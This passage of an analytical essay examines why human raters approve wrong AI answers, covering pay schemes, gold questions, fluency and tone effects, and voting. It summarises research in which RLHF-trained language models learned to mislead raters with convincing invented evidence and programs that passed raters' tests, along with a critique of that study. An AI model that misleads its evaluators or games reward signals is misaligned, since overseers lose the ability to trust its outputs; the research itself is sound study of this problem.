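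The exact size of the drop is less certain. Holstein and colleagues' averages give more weight to people who accepted almost everything or almost nothing. A simple average of the acceptance rates they report for each set of images is about 48 percent for the baseline, 21 percent for the flat bonus and 33 percent for the targeted one. The flat bonus still has a very large effect, but the targeted bonus looks weaker.

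The accuracy results need more caution. Holstein and colleagues report that both changes in overall accuracy were statistically significant, but each was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Two groups of 60 people can easily differ by that much by chance, and the weighting probably made the results look more certain than they are. The 7-point gain on the images where people did better is more promising, and it appeared where the theory predicted it. But at a quarter of a standard deviation, it also needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

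### Collecting the bonus without the work

Some participants earned the bonus without solving anything, by looking at the AI's suggestion, opening the second screen and choosing the same category. The scheme paid for any correct answer, so copying a correct suggestion earned as much as working out the answer independently.

People chose to solve the image themselves but gave the AI's answer 17 percent of the time in the baseline, 45 percent with the flat bonus and 32 percent with the targeted one. These figures overstate copying, because a person and an AI that independently recognise a dog will give the same answer. People with a bonus also opened the second screen more often, which gave them more chances to agree. But several participants admitted they had done it for the money. One wrote that even when the AI was correct, "I would tend to solve the task myself".

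The flat-bonus group opened the second screen for most images and still finished more images than anyone else, at about 11 seconds each. Copying takes little time, which may partly explain this speed. Solving may also have taken less than the 20 seconds the researchers assumed, in which case the flat bonus overpaid people for solving.

A developer could make the same mistake with raters. If it paid extra for opening a source, raters could open the source and close it without reading it. If it paid for time spent on a task, they could leave the page open. In both cases the developer would record more checking, but raters would accept wrong answers no less often.

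### Why accuracy hardly moved

Copying is only part of the explanation. Under the baseline, people accepted 73 percent of suggestions on images where the AI did better, but only 22 percent on images where people did better. They were already fairly good at deciding when to rely on the AI, perhaps because they could see its confidence. A bonus for solving more images therefore often paid them to replace a good suggestion with their own answer. On the images where people did better, they were already solving most of them themselves, but still got only about half of them right.

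This supports the effort view's account of behaviour, because people accepted suggestions when doing so earned them money and stopped when it didn't. It also shows that lack of effort is only one cause of mistakes, since people who try can still fail. In the maze study, by contrast, careful people could usually solve the task, and a larger accuracy bonus reduced overreliance.

Participants in the baseline accepted about four times as many suggestions as those with the flat bonus and were just as accurate. This makes it hard to use acceptance rates as a sign of bias, since someone who saw only those rates might have concluded that the baseline group trusted the AI far too much.

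An employer might not prefer the targeted bonus, even though it produced the highest accuracy. Multiplying the average number of images by the average accuracy gives roughly 16 correct answers per person in the baseline, 17 with the flat bonus and 15 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, which partly explains why people worked more slowly. It would suit an employer that loses a lot from each wrong answer, but not one that mainly needs many correct ones.

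### Paying for care that the employer cannot see

Without an answer key, an employer cannot see how careful a rater was. Since being careful takes effort from the rater but benefits the employer, this creates what economists call moral hazard.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, modelled this problem for raters who choose the better of two answers. They define a rater's care, η, as the share of comparisons that the rater treats carefully. The rater chooses as a randomly chosen careful person would on those comparisons, and picks either answer with equal probability on the rest. If 95 percent of careful people prefer answer A, a rater with η = 0.8 chooses it with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86 percent.

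One way to estimate η is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons. The chance that rater and expert agree is

½ + *k*η/2,

where *k* is close to 1 if both have clear and matching preferences and close to 0 if most comparisons could go either way. Suppose that careful people, including the expert, choose answer A 70 percent of the time. Then *k* is only 0.16. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert in 58 percent of cases, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the tasks agrees in 56.4 percent. A company would need a huge number of comparisons to tell them apart.

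Liu and colleagues estimated that, on three of four real datasets, even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 comparisons per rater to bring errors down to a reasonable level. If a rater completes 1,000 comparisons a week, experts would have to redo a few hundred of them. The company could hire the experts as raters instead, but it would then need a way to check their work.

The paper instead proposes showing raters some comparisons twice and counting how often they make the same choice. Here *k* is 1 − δ, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful rater repeats the choice 99 percent of the time, while a rater with η = 0.8 repeats it only 89 percent of the time. That difference is much easier to detect, and the company doesn't need an expert.

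The company must then base pay on the result, either through a bonus for passing a test or in proportion to the number of repeated choices that match. Luck affects the result either way, and raters who dislike risk want compensation for that, so the company does worse than if it could observe care directly. With *n* repeated comparisons, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for a bonus and 1/*n* for proportional pay. Going from 100 to 400 comparisons cuts the loss by about 56 percent with a bonus and 75 percent with proportional pay.

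If raters don't mind risk, the loss disappears, but pay still has to rise more steeply with agreement when the check is less informative. In the example above, each percentage point of agreement with the expert would have to be worth about six times as much as a percentage point of self-agreement. Liu and colleagues recommend repeated comparisons partly for this reason. They also find that proportional pay makes better use of the results than a bonus, at least once *n* is large.

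Their model fits over-acceptance badly because it treats careless choices as coin flips. A rater who saves effort is more likely to use a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer, and would then give the same verdict both times and look perfectly careful. Paying for consistency also gives raters a reason to adopt a shortcut, since it is quick and never fails the test. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem again, since the company pays for consistency because it can measure it, and may get it without care.

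### Gold questions

Gold questions, which have known answers, can expose a shortcut that repeated comparisons miss. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a scheme in which a company hides such questions among ordinary tasks and pays a bonus to raters who do well enough on them.

More gold questions make the test more precise, but they also let raters aim closer to the pass mark. Suppose raters must get 80 percent right and want to be about 97 percent sure of passing. With 25 gold questions, they need to be roughly 91 percent accurate to allow for bad luck, but with 400, about 84 percent is enough. An employer that wants 90 percent accuracy therefore has to raise the pass mark above 80 percent as it adds gold questions.

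Liu and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, because raters can more easily game a small set. The questions should have clear answers, so that a wrong choice shows a lack of care and not a difference in taste. They should also look like the other tasks, so that raters can't save their effort for the gold questions. To find such questions, the researchers suggest taking the comparisons where a reward model's predictions are most confident and having people review them.

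They tested the second requirement with 90 people, who each judged which answer was safer in nine comparisons. Two of these were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

Among people with disguised gold questions, those who passed were 92 percent accurate on the other seven comparisons and those who failed were 81 percent accurate. With the obvious instructions, the figures were 90 and 83 percent. Disguised questions therefore seemed better at identifying careful raters, but the evidence is thin, because the gap between passing and failing raters was only about 0.8 of a comparison out of seven with disguised questions and 0.5 with obvious instructions. The experiment also can't show whether gold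 questions make people more careful, because everyone had them and everyone could earn the bonus.

Choosing the questions on which a reward model has the highest confidence also makes over-acceptance harder to catch. Those questions are likely to be easy, so a rater who only skims may pass them all. The reward model was also trained on human ratings, so if earlier raters preferred polished wrong answers, it may have high confidence on the comparisons they got wrong.

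An employer could instead plant errors in correct answers, using errors that only a check would reveal. This also makes each audit more effective, because every audited task contains an error. In the earlier example, only a tenth of the randomly audited tasks did, so auditing 5 percent of tasks required a $750 penalty. If planted errors make up 5 percent of the queue, a check has a 4 percent chance (0.05 × 0.8) of finding one, so a $75 penalty is enough. The employer has to write convincing errors and gives up 5 percent of its raters' work, but it no longer needs a penalty that few raters could afford.

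### When the employer would also skip the check

An employer that could see how careful each rater was might still not want to pay for full care. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, each further increase in care burdens the rater at least as much as the last and adds at most as much value to the data. The employer should stop paying for more care when the extra pay would exceed the extra value. Under the paper's simulation formulas, this happens at a care level of about 94 percent. That figure isn't based on data from real raters, but it illustrates how a well-informed employer could knowingly accept some careless ratings.

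For a single answer, a check is worth paying for if

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c* + *m*,

where *L* is the employer's loss from a wrong label and *m* is the cost of making sure that the rater really checks. Suppose monitoring adds $1 to the $3 check in the earlier example. The loss then has to exceed $50 if 90 percent of answers are correct, and $250 if 98 percent are. An employer might reasonably leave most training data unchecked, then pay for careful work in a final safety test where a few ratings could decide whether it releases a model.

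Quantity can also make up for carelessness. With $4,000, an employer could buy 4,000 quick comparisons at $1 each or 1,000 checked ones at $4 each. Suppose raters choose the worse answer in 10 percent of the quick comparisons and 2 percent of the checked ones. If those errors are random, *n* comparisons with an error rate of *e* are worth roughly *n*(1 − 2*e*)² perfect ones. The quick set is then worth about 2,560 perfect comparisons and the checked set about 920, so the employer should prefer the quick set.

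The calculation fails if quick raters tend to make the same mistakes, because buying more of their ratings then only reinforces the wrong choice in the reward model. In that case, the smaller, checked set could be the better purchase, even at four times the price per rating.

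## Fluency as a sign that an answer is right

A rater who approves an answer without checking it still needs some reason to think it is correct. One reason is the base rate. If most answers in the queue are right, this one probably is too. The other is the rater's impression from a quick reading, which depends largely on the answer's fluency. Judging by fluency takes almost no effort, but it is sensible only if fluent answers in that queue are right more often than clumsy ones.

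### Clumsy errors and smooth ones

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and 90 percent of the correct answers are fluent. If only 30 percent of the wrong answers are fluent, good writing is real evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a fluent answer is correct are

odds for any answer in the queue × (share of correct answers that are fluent ÷ share of wrong answers that are fluent).

Here the odds that a fluent answer is correct are 4 × (0.9 ÷ 0.3), or 12 to 1, which is a 92 percent chance. If wrong answers become as fluent as correct ones, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, so the rater learns nothing from fluency.

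The table follows a rater who checks only the clumsy answers, and whose checks find 80 percent of errors.

| Share of wrong answers that are fluent | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fluent answer is correct | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| Chance that a clumsy answer is correct | 36% | 50% | 80% |
| Answers the rater checks, out of 100 | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong answers the rater accepts, out of 20 | 8.8 | 13.6 | 18.4 |
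| Over-acceptance | 44% | 68% | 92% |

In the first column, the rater uses limited time well, because checking a clumsy answer has a 51 percent chance of finding an error, compared with 6 percent for a fluent one. In the last column, the chance is 16 percent for both. Over-acceptance more than doubles, although the rater follows the same routine and the queue still contains 20 wrong answers. A rater who learned this routine when errors were clumsy might not notice that it had stopped working.

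### Why people believe what is easy to read

Psychologists have studied a narrower kind of fluency, which is how easily a person takes in a statement. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, review experiments in which people were more likely to judge a statement true if they had seen it before, if it rhymed, or if its lettering stood out clearly from the background. One test statement was "Osorno is in Chile", whose truth does not depend on how clearly the lettering stands out.

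Reber and Unkelbach nevertheless defend the habit. They consider only statements a person has seen before, and assume that the true and false ones have become equally easy to read. The chance that a fluent statement is true then equals the share of true statements among those the person has seen. If that share is above half, believing fluent statements beats guessing. In their example, 90 percent of the statements are true and people believe 60 percent of both the true and the false ones, so they are right 58 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). Someone who believed every statement would be right 90 percent of the time.

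This is the situation in the last column of the table. A fluent answer's chance of being right is just the base rate, so a rater would have as much reason to approve a clumsy one. Fluency adds information only if false statements are harder to read than true ones. Reber and Unkelbach knew of no direct evidence that they are, but gave reasons to expect it. For example, a pyramid has one true height and countless false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one. This is little help to someone judging a language model's prose, because the model can state a false height as smoothly as the true one.

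People can also learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. In one experiment in the review, some participants practised on a set of statements in which all the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards they believed hard-to-read statements more often than easy ones. Trust in fluency therefore looks more like a learned expectation than a fixed reflex. Raters might revise it if they regularly saw fluent answers turn out to be wrong, but few get such feedback.

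### Assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from raters. They asked several language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out the models' refusals.

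| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in about twice as many authoritative answers as cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found errors in less than a third as many authoritative answers as cautious ones. Among these answers, the assertive ones were more likely to be wrong, but crowdworkers treated an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false. The researchers' figures come from only 50 or 60 answers in each style, and the people checking them knew what the study was about, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

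The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay gave them little reason to. They earned 60p for each pair of answers, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error. Haste can explain why they missed so many errors overall, but it doesn't by itself explain why they missed more in the authoritative answers, since the pay was the same for every style. Perhaps they looked up only what sounded doubtful, as the rater in the first table does.

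Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers were more likely to mark these off-topic answers as factually wrong, although an answer's truth does not depend on the question. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression of the whole answer and then judge each kind of error in line with it.

### Long explanations

In the crowdworker study, style could have affected both what people believed and what they bothered to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring belief alone. Each of its 301 participants saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions were either multiple-choice, on academic subjects that most participants knew too little about to answer,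 or trivia that they were not allowed to look up.

In the second of two experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest replies had about nine words and gave only the model's confidence in its answer. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies, where 0.5 is guessing.

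Length changed what participants believed, and didn't just save them effort, since entering 60 percent takes no more work than entering 90 percent. Length didn't indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had assigned it without regard to accuracy, but participants couldn't have known this. People who can explain an answer at length often do know more about it, so participants may have applied a reasonable rule in a setting where it didn't hold.

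Following the model was also sensible given how little participants knew. On the multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

Some wording did help. People lowered their confidence when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and Steyvers and colleagues calculated that people would separate right from wrong answers better if such phrases matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers derived that confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, and it scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. People who read the model's ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, so the explanations left out information that would have helped them.

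A model's tone can be almost unrelated to its internal certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.064 between them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the researchers prompted for explanations with different levels of assertiveness, which would weaken the link, so the figure may understate how closely tone matches certainty in ordinary answers.

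*One Bias After Another* (2026) looked for the same preferences in reward models. It tested five high-quality models and found that problems with length and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how a language model changes after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent, but in a test set called Marketplace the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric. These results suggest that training can reward style separately from truth, but they don't measure how many errors human raters miss.

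### Raters before and after a model's training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured over-acceptance directly. They compared each of two small language models, with about 7 billion parameters apiece, before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve the problems it was given.

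The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other used a general reward model, fitted to the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because pilot raters had relied on a few simple tests.

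Thirty-five people recruited through the freelance platform Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers about passages. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

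Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a passage question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, pay ranged from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Setting | Raters' error rate, before → after training | Over-acceptance, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
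| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made raters more likely to approve the models' answers, but barely made the answers more accurate. To compare wrong answers to the same questions, Wen and colleagues calculated over-acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

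Raters put in at least as much work after the models were trained as before. On passages they used the full three minutes both before and after. On programs they spent slightly longer, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the errors had become harder to see. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, or offered evidence that made no sense. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs contained fewer of the mistakes that raters usually looked for first, their tangled structure made them harder to follow, and some passed every test a rater wrote.

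Training moved these raters towards the right-hand column of the first table. They had been using contradictions and obvious bugs to find wrong answers, and those signs became rarer while the errors remained.

### Why 58.5 percent is worse than saving effort

A rater who wanted only to save effort could have flipped a coin between the two options. That would give an error rate of 50 percent, however accurate the model was, and an average payment of $2.25 per question. The raters instead spent three minutes on each question, had an error rate of 58.5 percent, and earned about $2.12 per question.

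A general habit of approving answers doesn't explain the result either. Raters who approved 65.1 percent of all answers, whether right or wrong, would have an error rate of 58.5 percent only if the model were wrong on about 78 percent of the questions, far more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing between two options. If the model was right half the time, raters would have approved about 65 percent of its wrong answers but only 48 percent of its right ones. This estimate is rough because over-acceptance comes from a subset of the questions.

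The raters were therefore relying on misleading information. The deadline explains why they used the model's argument and not the whole passage. But if they had known that a convincing argument was poor evidence in this queue, they would have ignored it and done better with less work. They must have believed that it was a sign of a correct answer. That belief was wrong here, though it may be reasonable in most of life, where people who argue well from evidence are often right.

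The case is weaker with the general reward. An error rate of 48.2 percent is close to chance, which suggests that raters could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, but not that something actively misled them. Raters still did better than chance on programs.

### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code behind these results and found serious problems with the training. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, and about 87 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its reward mainly by sounding right.

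They then repeated the training with the general reward, using full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, so they no longer saw the pattern Wen and colleagues had reported, in which the reward rises but accuracy doesn't. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern may therefore also depend on the older model or on other details of the setup.

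*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They said that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated human raters who don't have time to read it. The second point has some merit, since a rater with three minutes for a 15-minute text also has to judge much of an argument by how it sounds. But a developer could give its reward model the full text even if its raters never read it.

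The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it does less damage to the findings about raters. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, in which raters accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers even though they were paid for accuracy. They also examined the programming task less closely. They found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The results show how raters respond to answers that training has made persuasive but not accurate, but not how often today's much larger models produce such answers.

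### Shared errors and careless guesses

A developer can reduce the harm from careless raters by collecting several verdicts on each pair of answers and taking the majority. This works if the raters' errors are independent. If each rater correctly judges the 40 percent of pairs they check and guesses at random on the rest, each is right 70 percent of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), and a majority of five is right 84 percent of the time.

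Now suppose that raters choose the more fluent answer 90 percent of the time, and that the more fluent answer is correct in three quarters of the pairs. Each rater is again right 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), but this time the raters tend to make their mistakes on the same pairs.

| Number of raters | Majority is right, independent guesses | Majority is right, shared preference for fluency |
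|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 75% |

Adding raters cannot raise the second column above 75 percent, because the majority nearly always picks the fluent answer. Agreement would also mislead the developer, since two raters who share the preference for fluent answers agree on 82 percent of pairs, compared with 58 percent for two independent guessers.

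This difference affects what the reward model learns. If a share *s* of raters prefers one answer in a pair, the reward model's training loss is lowest when that answer scores higher by ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). With independent guesses, the correct answer scores about 0.85 higher in every pair. Guessing shrinks this lead but doesn't reverse it. With the shared preference, the wrong answer scores about 2.2 higher in a quarter of the pairs, so those pairs train the reward model to favor the wrong answer.

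When raters judge one answer at a time, those who skip the check probably approve it, so even unrelated lapses lead to the same verdict. If each of five raters has an independent 40 percent chance of catching a particular error, a majority will catch it only 32 percent of the time. A developer that rechecked every answer rejected by at least one rater would catch 92 percent of such errors, but it would also recheck some correct answers. Hosking and colleagues used the most common of four verdicts on each answer, which may partly explain why their crowdworkers appeared to miss so much.

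When every rater misses an error for the same reason, no voting rule helps. The developer then needs someone who uses different evidence, such as a specialist or a rater with enough time to read the source.

### How hard recruiters work with a better AI

Raters also rely on what they have heard about a model's accuracy. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which Dell'Acqua varied what 181 professional recruiters heard about this. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international skills survey, so Dell'Acqua knew each candidate's mathematical ability.

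Some recruiters worked alone, while others saw an AI's recommendations and knew roughly how accurate it was. They earned their usual hourly rate for an hour's work, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The table shows estimates for the other 32.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
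| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 percent accurate AI followed it more often than those with the 75 percent accurate AI and spent about a third less time on each application. This fits the effort view, since checking is worth less when the advice is usually right. But recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference came from the weaker AI slowing people down, perhaps because it takes time to decide whether to overrule advice that is often wrong.

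Dell'Acqua concludes that people may decide better with a worse AI, but the evidence is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI's advantage was clearer on a score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but was still only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

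Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85 percent AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had followed it, but using their own judgment, they were right only 74 percent of the time. Even recruiters who were told the AI was more than 99 percent accurate overruled it in 15 percent of cases. These recruiters trusted the AI too little, which people who defer to machines by habit would not have done, particularly with a bonus at stake.

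Too little trust in AI can help an employer. In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a person works on a case only if the AI's advice leaves them unsure enough, and anyone who works on a case gets it right. Someone who underestimates the AI therefore works on more cases and makes fewer mistakes, but spends effort that a better-informed person would save. The recruiters don't fit the model's assumption, since they were right only 72 percent of the time on their own. The argument applies better to tasks where a careful check nearly always gives the right answer.

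### As answers improve and errors become harder to find

Training on human ratings can make a model's remaining errors harder to find, even if the model never learns to mislead anyone. Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, of which 140 contain flaws that raters notice and 60 read well. If training on their ratings corrects 90 percent of the answers with noticeable flaws and none of the others, 74 wrong answers remain. The model's accuracy rises from 80 to about 93 percent, but the share of its errors that read well rises from 30 to 81 percent.

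The next table compares two invented queues of 1,000 answers. In both, 90 percent of correct answers are fluent, and the rater checks only clumsy answers.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 950 |
| Share of wrong answers that are fluent | 30% | 90% |
| Share of errors that a check finds | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a fluent answer is correct | 92% | 95% |
| Wrong answers the rater catches | 112 | 2 |
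| Wrong answers the rater accepts | 88 | 48 |
| Over-acceptance | 44% | 96% |

The rater has more reason to trust a fluent answer from the later model, even though fluency no longer distinguishes that model's right answers from its wrong ones. The rater also accepts fewer wrong answers, which is good for users. Yet over-acceptance has more than doubled, with no change in the rater's routine.

These ratings have lost nearly all their value for a developer that wants to find the remaining errors. At $1 per answer, the developer pays about $9 for each error that raters catch in the first queue and $500 in the second. Asking raters to be more suspicious of fluent answers would not help much, because 95 percent of those answers are correct and a check catches fewer than half of the wrong ones. The developer would have to give raters a better way to check answers, or a way to pick out doubtful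 ones that doesn't depend on fluency.

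## Telling bias from a sensible saving of effort

A rater can accept 96 percent of wrong answers and still be working sensibly, as in the later model's queue, so missed errors are weak evidence of carelessness. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the same point about people who supervise automated systems in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Someone who watches several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even a perfect monitor will miss some failures. They argued that researchers can call someone complacent only after working out the best rate of checking and finding that the person checks less often than that.

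### A benchmark for checking

A sampling model can supply this benchmark by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finding the one with the lowest penalty. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes such a model for a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks at once and automation took care of one of them.

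The model was then applied to data from an earlier experiment. People using automation with constant, high reliability had monitored it poorly, which looked like complacency. By the model's measure, their monitoring was less efficient, but it improved over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they had grown complacent. They may have been learning the job, although the improvement doesn't show that they ever reached the best strategy.

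In this model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but under the checking rule, a rater should check less as answers improve. Two reasonable benchmarks can therefore lead to different judgments of the same person, and whether a charge of complacency is justified depends on which downsides of checking and of not checking the benchmark includes.

The benchmark for raters has to cover which answers they check as well as how many. Suppose a rater has an hour for 20 answers. Reading them takes 40 minutes, which leaves time for four five-minute checks. A check has an 80 percent chance of catching an error. Five of the answers look doubtful, and each has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. The other 15 each have a 4 percent chance.

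| | Errors in the queue, on average | Errors caught | Over-acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks four doubtful answers | 2.6 | 1.28 | 51% |
| Checks four answers at random | 2.6 | 0.42 | 84% |
| Checks nothing | 2.6 | 0 | 100% |

Nobody could do better than 51 percent in that hour, so a rater who accepts half of the wrong answers is not at fault. The rater in the second row works just as hard but chooses badly which answers to check. A researcher would miss this difference by counting only checks, and might mistake the bad choices for laziness by counting only missed errors.

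### When any behaviour looks rational

A benchmark that includes effort is open to the same objection as rational inattention, because a researcher who infers the effort from behaviour can make any behaviour look rational. Suppose 10 percent of answers are wrong, a check finds 80 percent of errors, and $10 depends on each verdict. A check is then worth 80 cents on average. If the rater skips it, the researcher concludes that the effort felt worse than losing 80 cents. If the employer raises the stake to $100 and the rater still skips the check, the researcher concludes that the effort felt worse than losing $8. If the rater checks in the morning but not in the afternoon, the researcher concludes that tiredness made the effort feel worse.

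The effort view can also be defended by assuming that a rater who skipped a valuable check believed only 1 percent of answers were wrong. If such assumptions can make the view fit any observation, then no observation supports it. Calling every accepted error a bias is no better, because it renames the error without explaining it.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, offer a way out. They ask researchers to state what a mental process is for, which operations the mind can perform and what those operations cost. The researchers then derive the best method available, test its predictions and revise their assumptions if the predictions fail. The best method is the one that maximises

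average value of the result − average cost of using the method,

where the choice is limited to methods that a human brain can carry out.

Lieder and Griffiths think people don't need to solve this problem themselves, because evolution and learning have usually found a workable rule of thumb already. They cite a proof that satisficing, with a threshold that adapts to circumstances, is the best strategy for certain decisions where gathering information takes time or effort. A rater who stops checking when nothing seems wrong could therefore be close to the best strategy without calculating anything, if experience has set the threshold well.

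Lieder and Griffiths answer the objection by counting a rule of thumb as rational only if it is ideal given the person's actual limits, not hypothetical ones. Researchers therefore need to measure those limits independently. Lieder and Griffiths also suggest reserving the term "cognitive bias" for departures from this standard. By that definition, skipping a check that isn't worth the effort is not a bias, even if it leads to a wrong verdict.

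A researcher could first require raters to check some practice answers completely. Suppose each check takes four minutes and the checks find 85 percent of errors. At 25 cents a minute, the time costs $1 per check. The researcher then lets raters choose between two tasks of equal length and fixed pay, only one of which includes a check, and finds that they want another 20 cents for that one, which brings the full cost to $1.20. If raters believe that 90 percent of answers are correct, a check is worthwhile when the bonus for a correct verdict is more than about $14 ($1.20 ÷ (0.1 × 0.85)). Sensible raters should therefore skip the check for a $10 bonus and do it for a $20 one. If they still skip it for $20, the researcher can't explain this by assuming a higher cost, because the cost has already been measured.

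Tests like this can show that people put in the wrong amount of effort, and sometimes that means too much. Lieder and Griffiths describe research on quick visual judgments, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. People gathered more evidence before deciding than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy called for.

Researchers can still abuse the method by revising the assumed limits when a prediction fails, and after enough revisions the original objection would apply again. They can guard against this by measuring how much effort checking takes on one set of answers and predicting behaviour on another. The method is also awkward to apply to rating. Lieder and Griffiths warn that their approach is hard to use while people are adapting to a new environment, or when their performance has no serious consequences. Many raters are new to the work and seldom learn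 which of their verdicts were wrong, so those who depart from the best strategy may not have had the chance to find it.

### Where the two views predict different behaviour

Once a researcher has fixed the effort and stakes involved, the effort view and the bias view make different predictions. The table states a strong form of each prediction, with the closest evidence from people judging language models' answers.

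| Situation | Raters who save effort sensibly | Raters who defer to machines | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking becomes cheaper | Accept fewer wrong answers | Change little | Kim and colleagues found 10 points less agreement with wrong answers when links were available |
| Correct verdicts pay more | Check more, if checking helps | Change little | Wen and colleagues paid for accuracy but did not compare different bonuses |
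| Style carries no information | Learn to ignore it | Keep responding to it | Tone affected verdicts in the study by Hosking and colleagues, and length affected confidence in the one by Steyvers and colleagues |
| The rater has completed a check | Err only if the evidence was unclear or they misread it | Sometimes approve despite clear contrary evidence | People who opened a link in the study by Kim and colleagues still accepted 63% of wrong answers |
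| Most answers are wrong, and raters know it | Reject answers unread | Keep approving them | Half the answers Kim and colleagues used were wrong, but participants did not know this |

Kim's study tested the first prediction fairly directly, although its participants were answering questions rather than working as raters. The prediction also held for large mazes. Bonuses changed behaviour in the maze and photograph experiments, but neither involved language models.

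The studies of style directly test whether it sways people, but they don't separate the two views, because trust in style may be a sensible habit learned elsewhere. To separate them, a researcher would have to give raters feedback and see whether that trust fades. Kim's results offer only hints about the last two predictions, because opening a page is not a complete check and participants didn't know how many answers were wrong.

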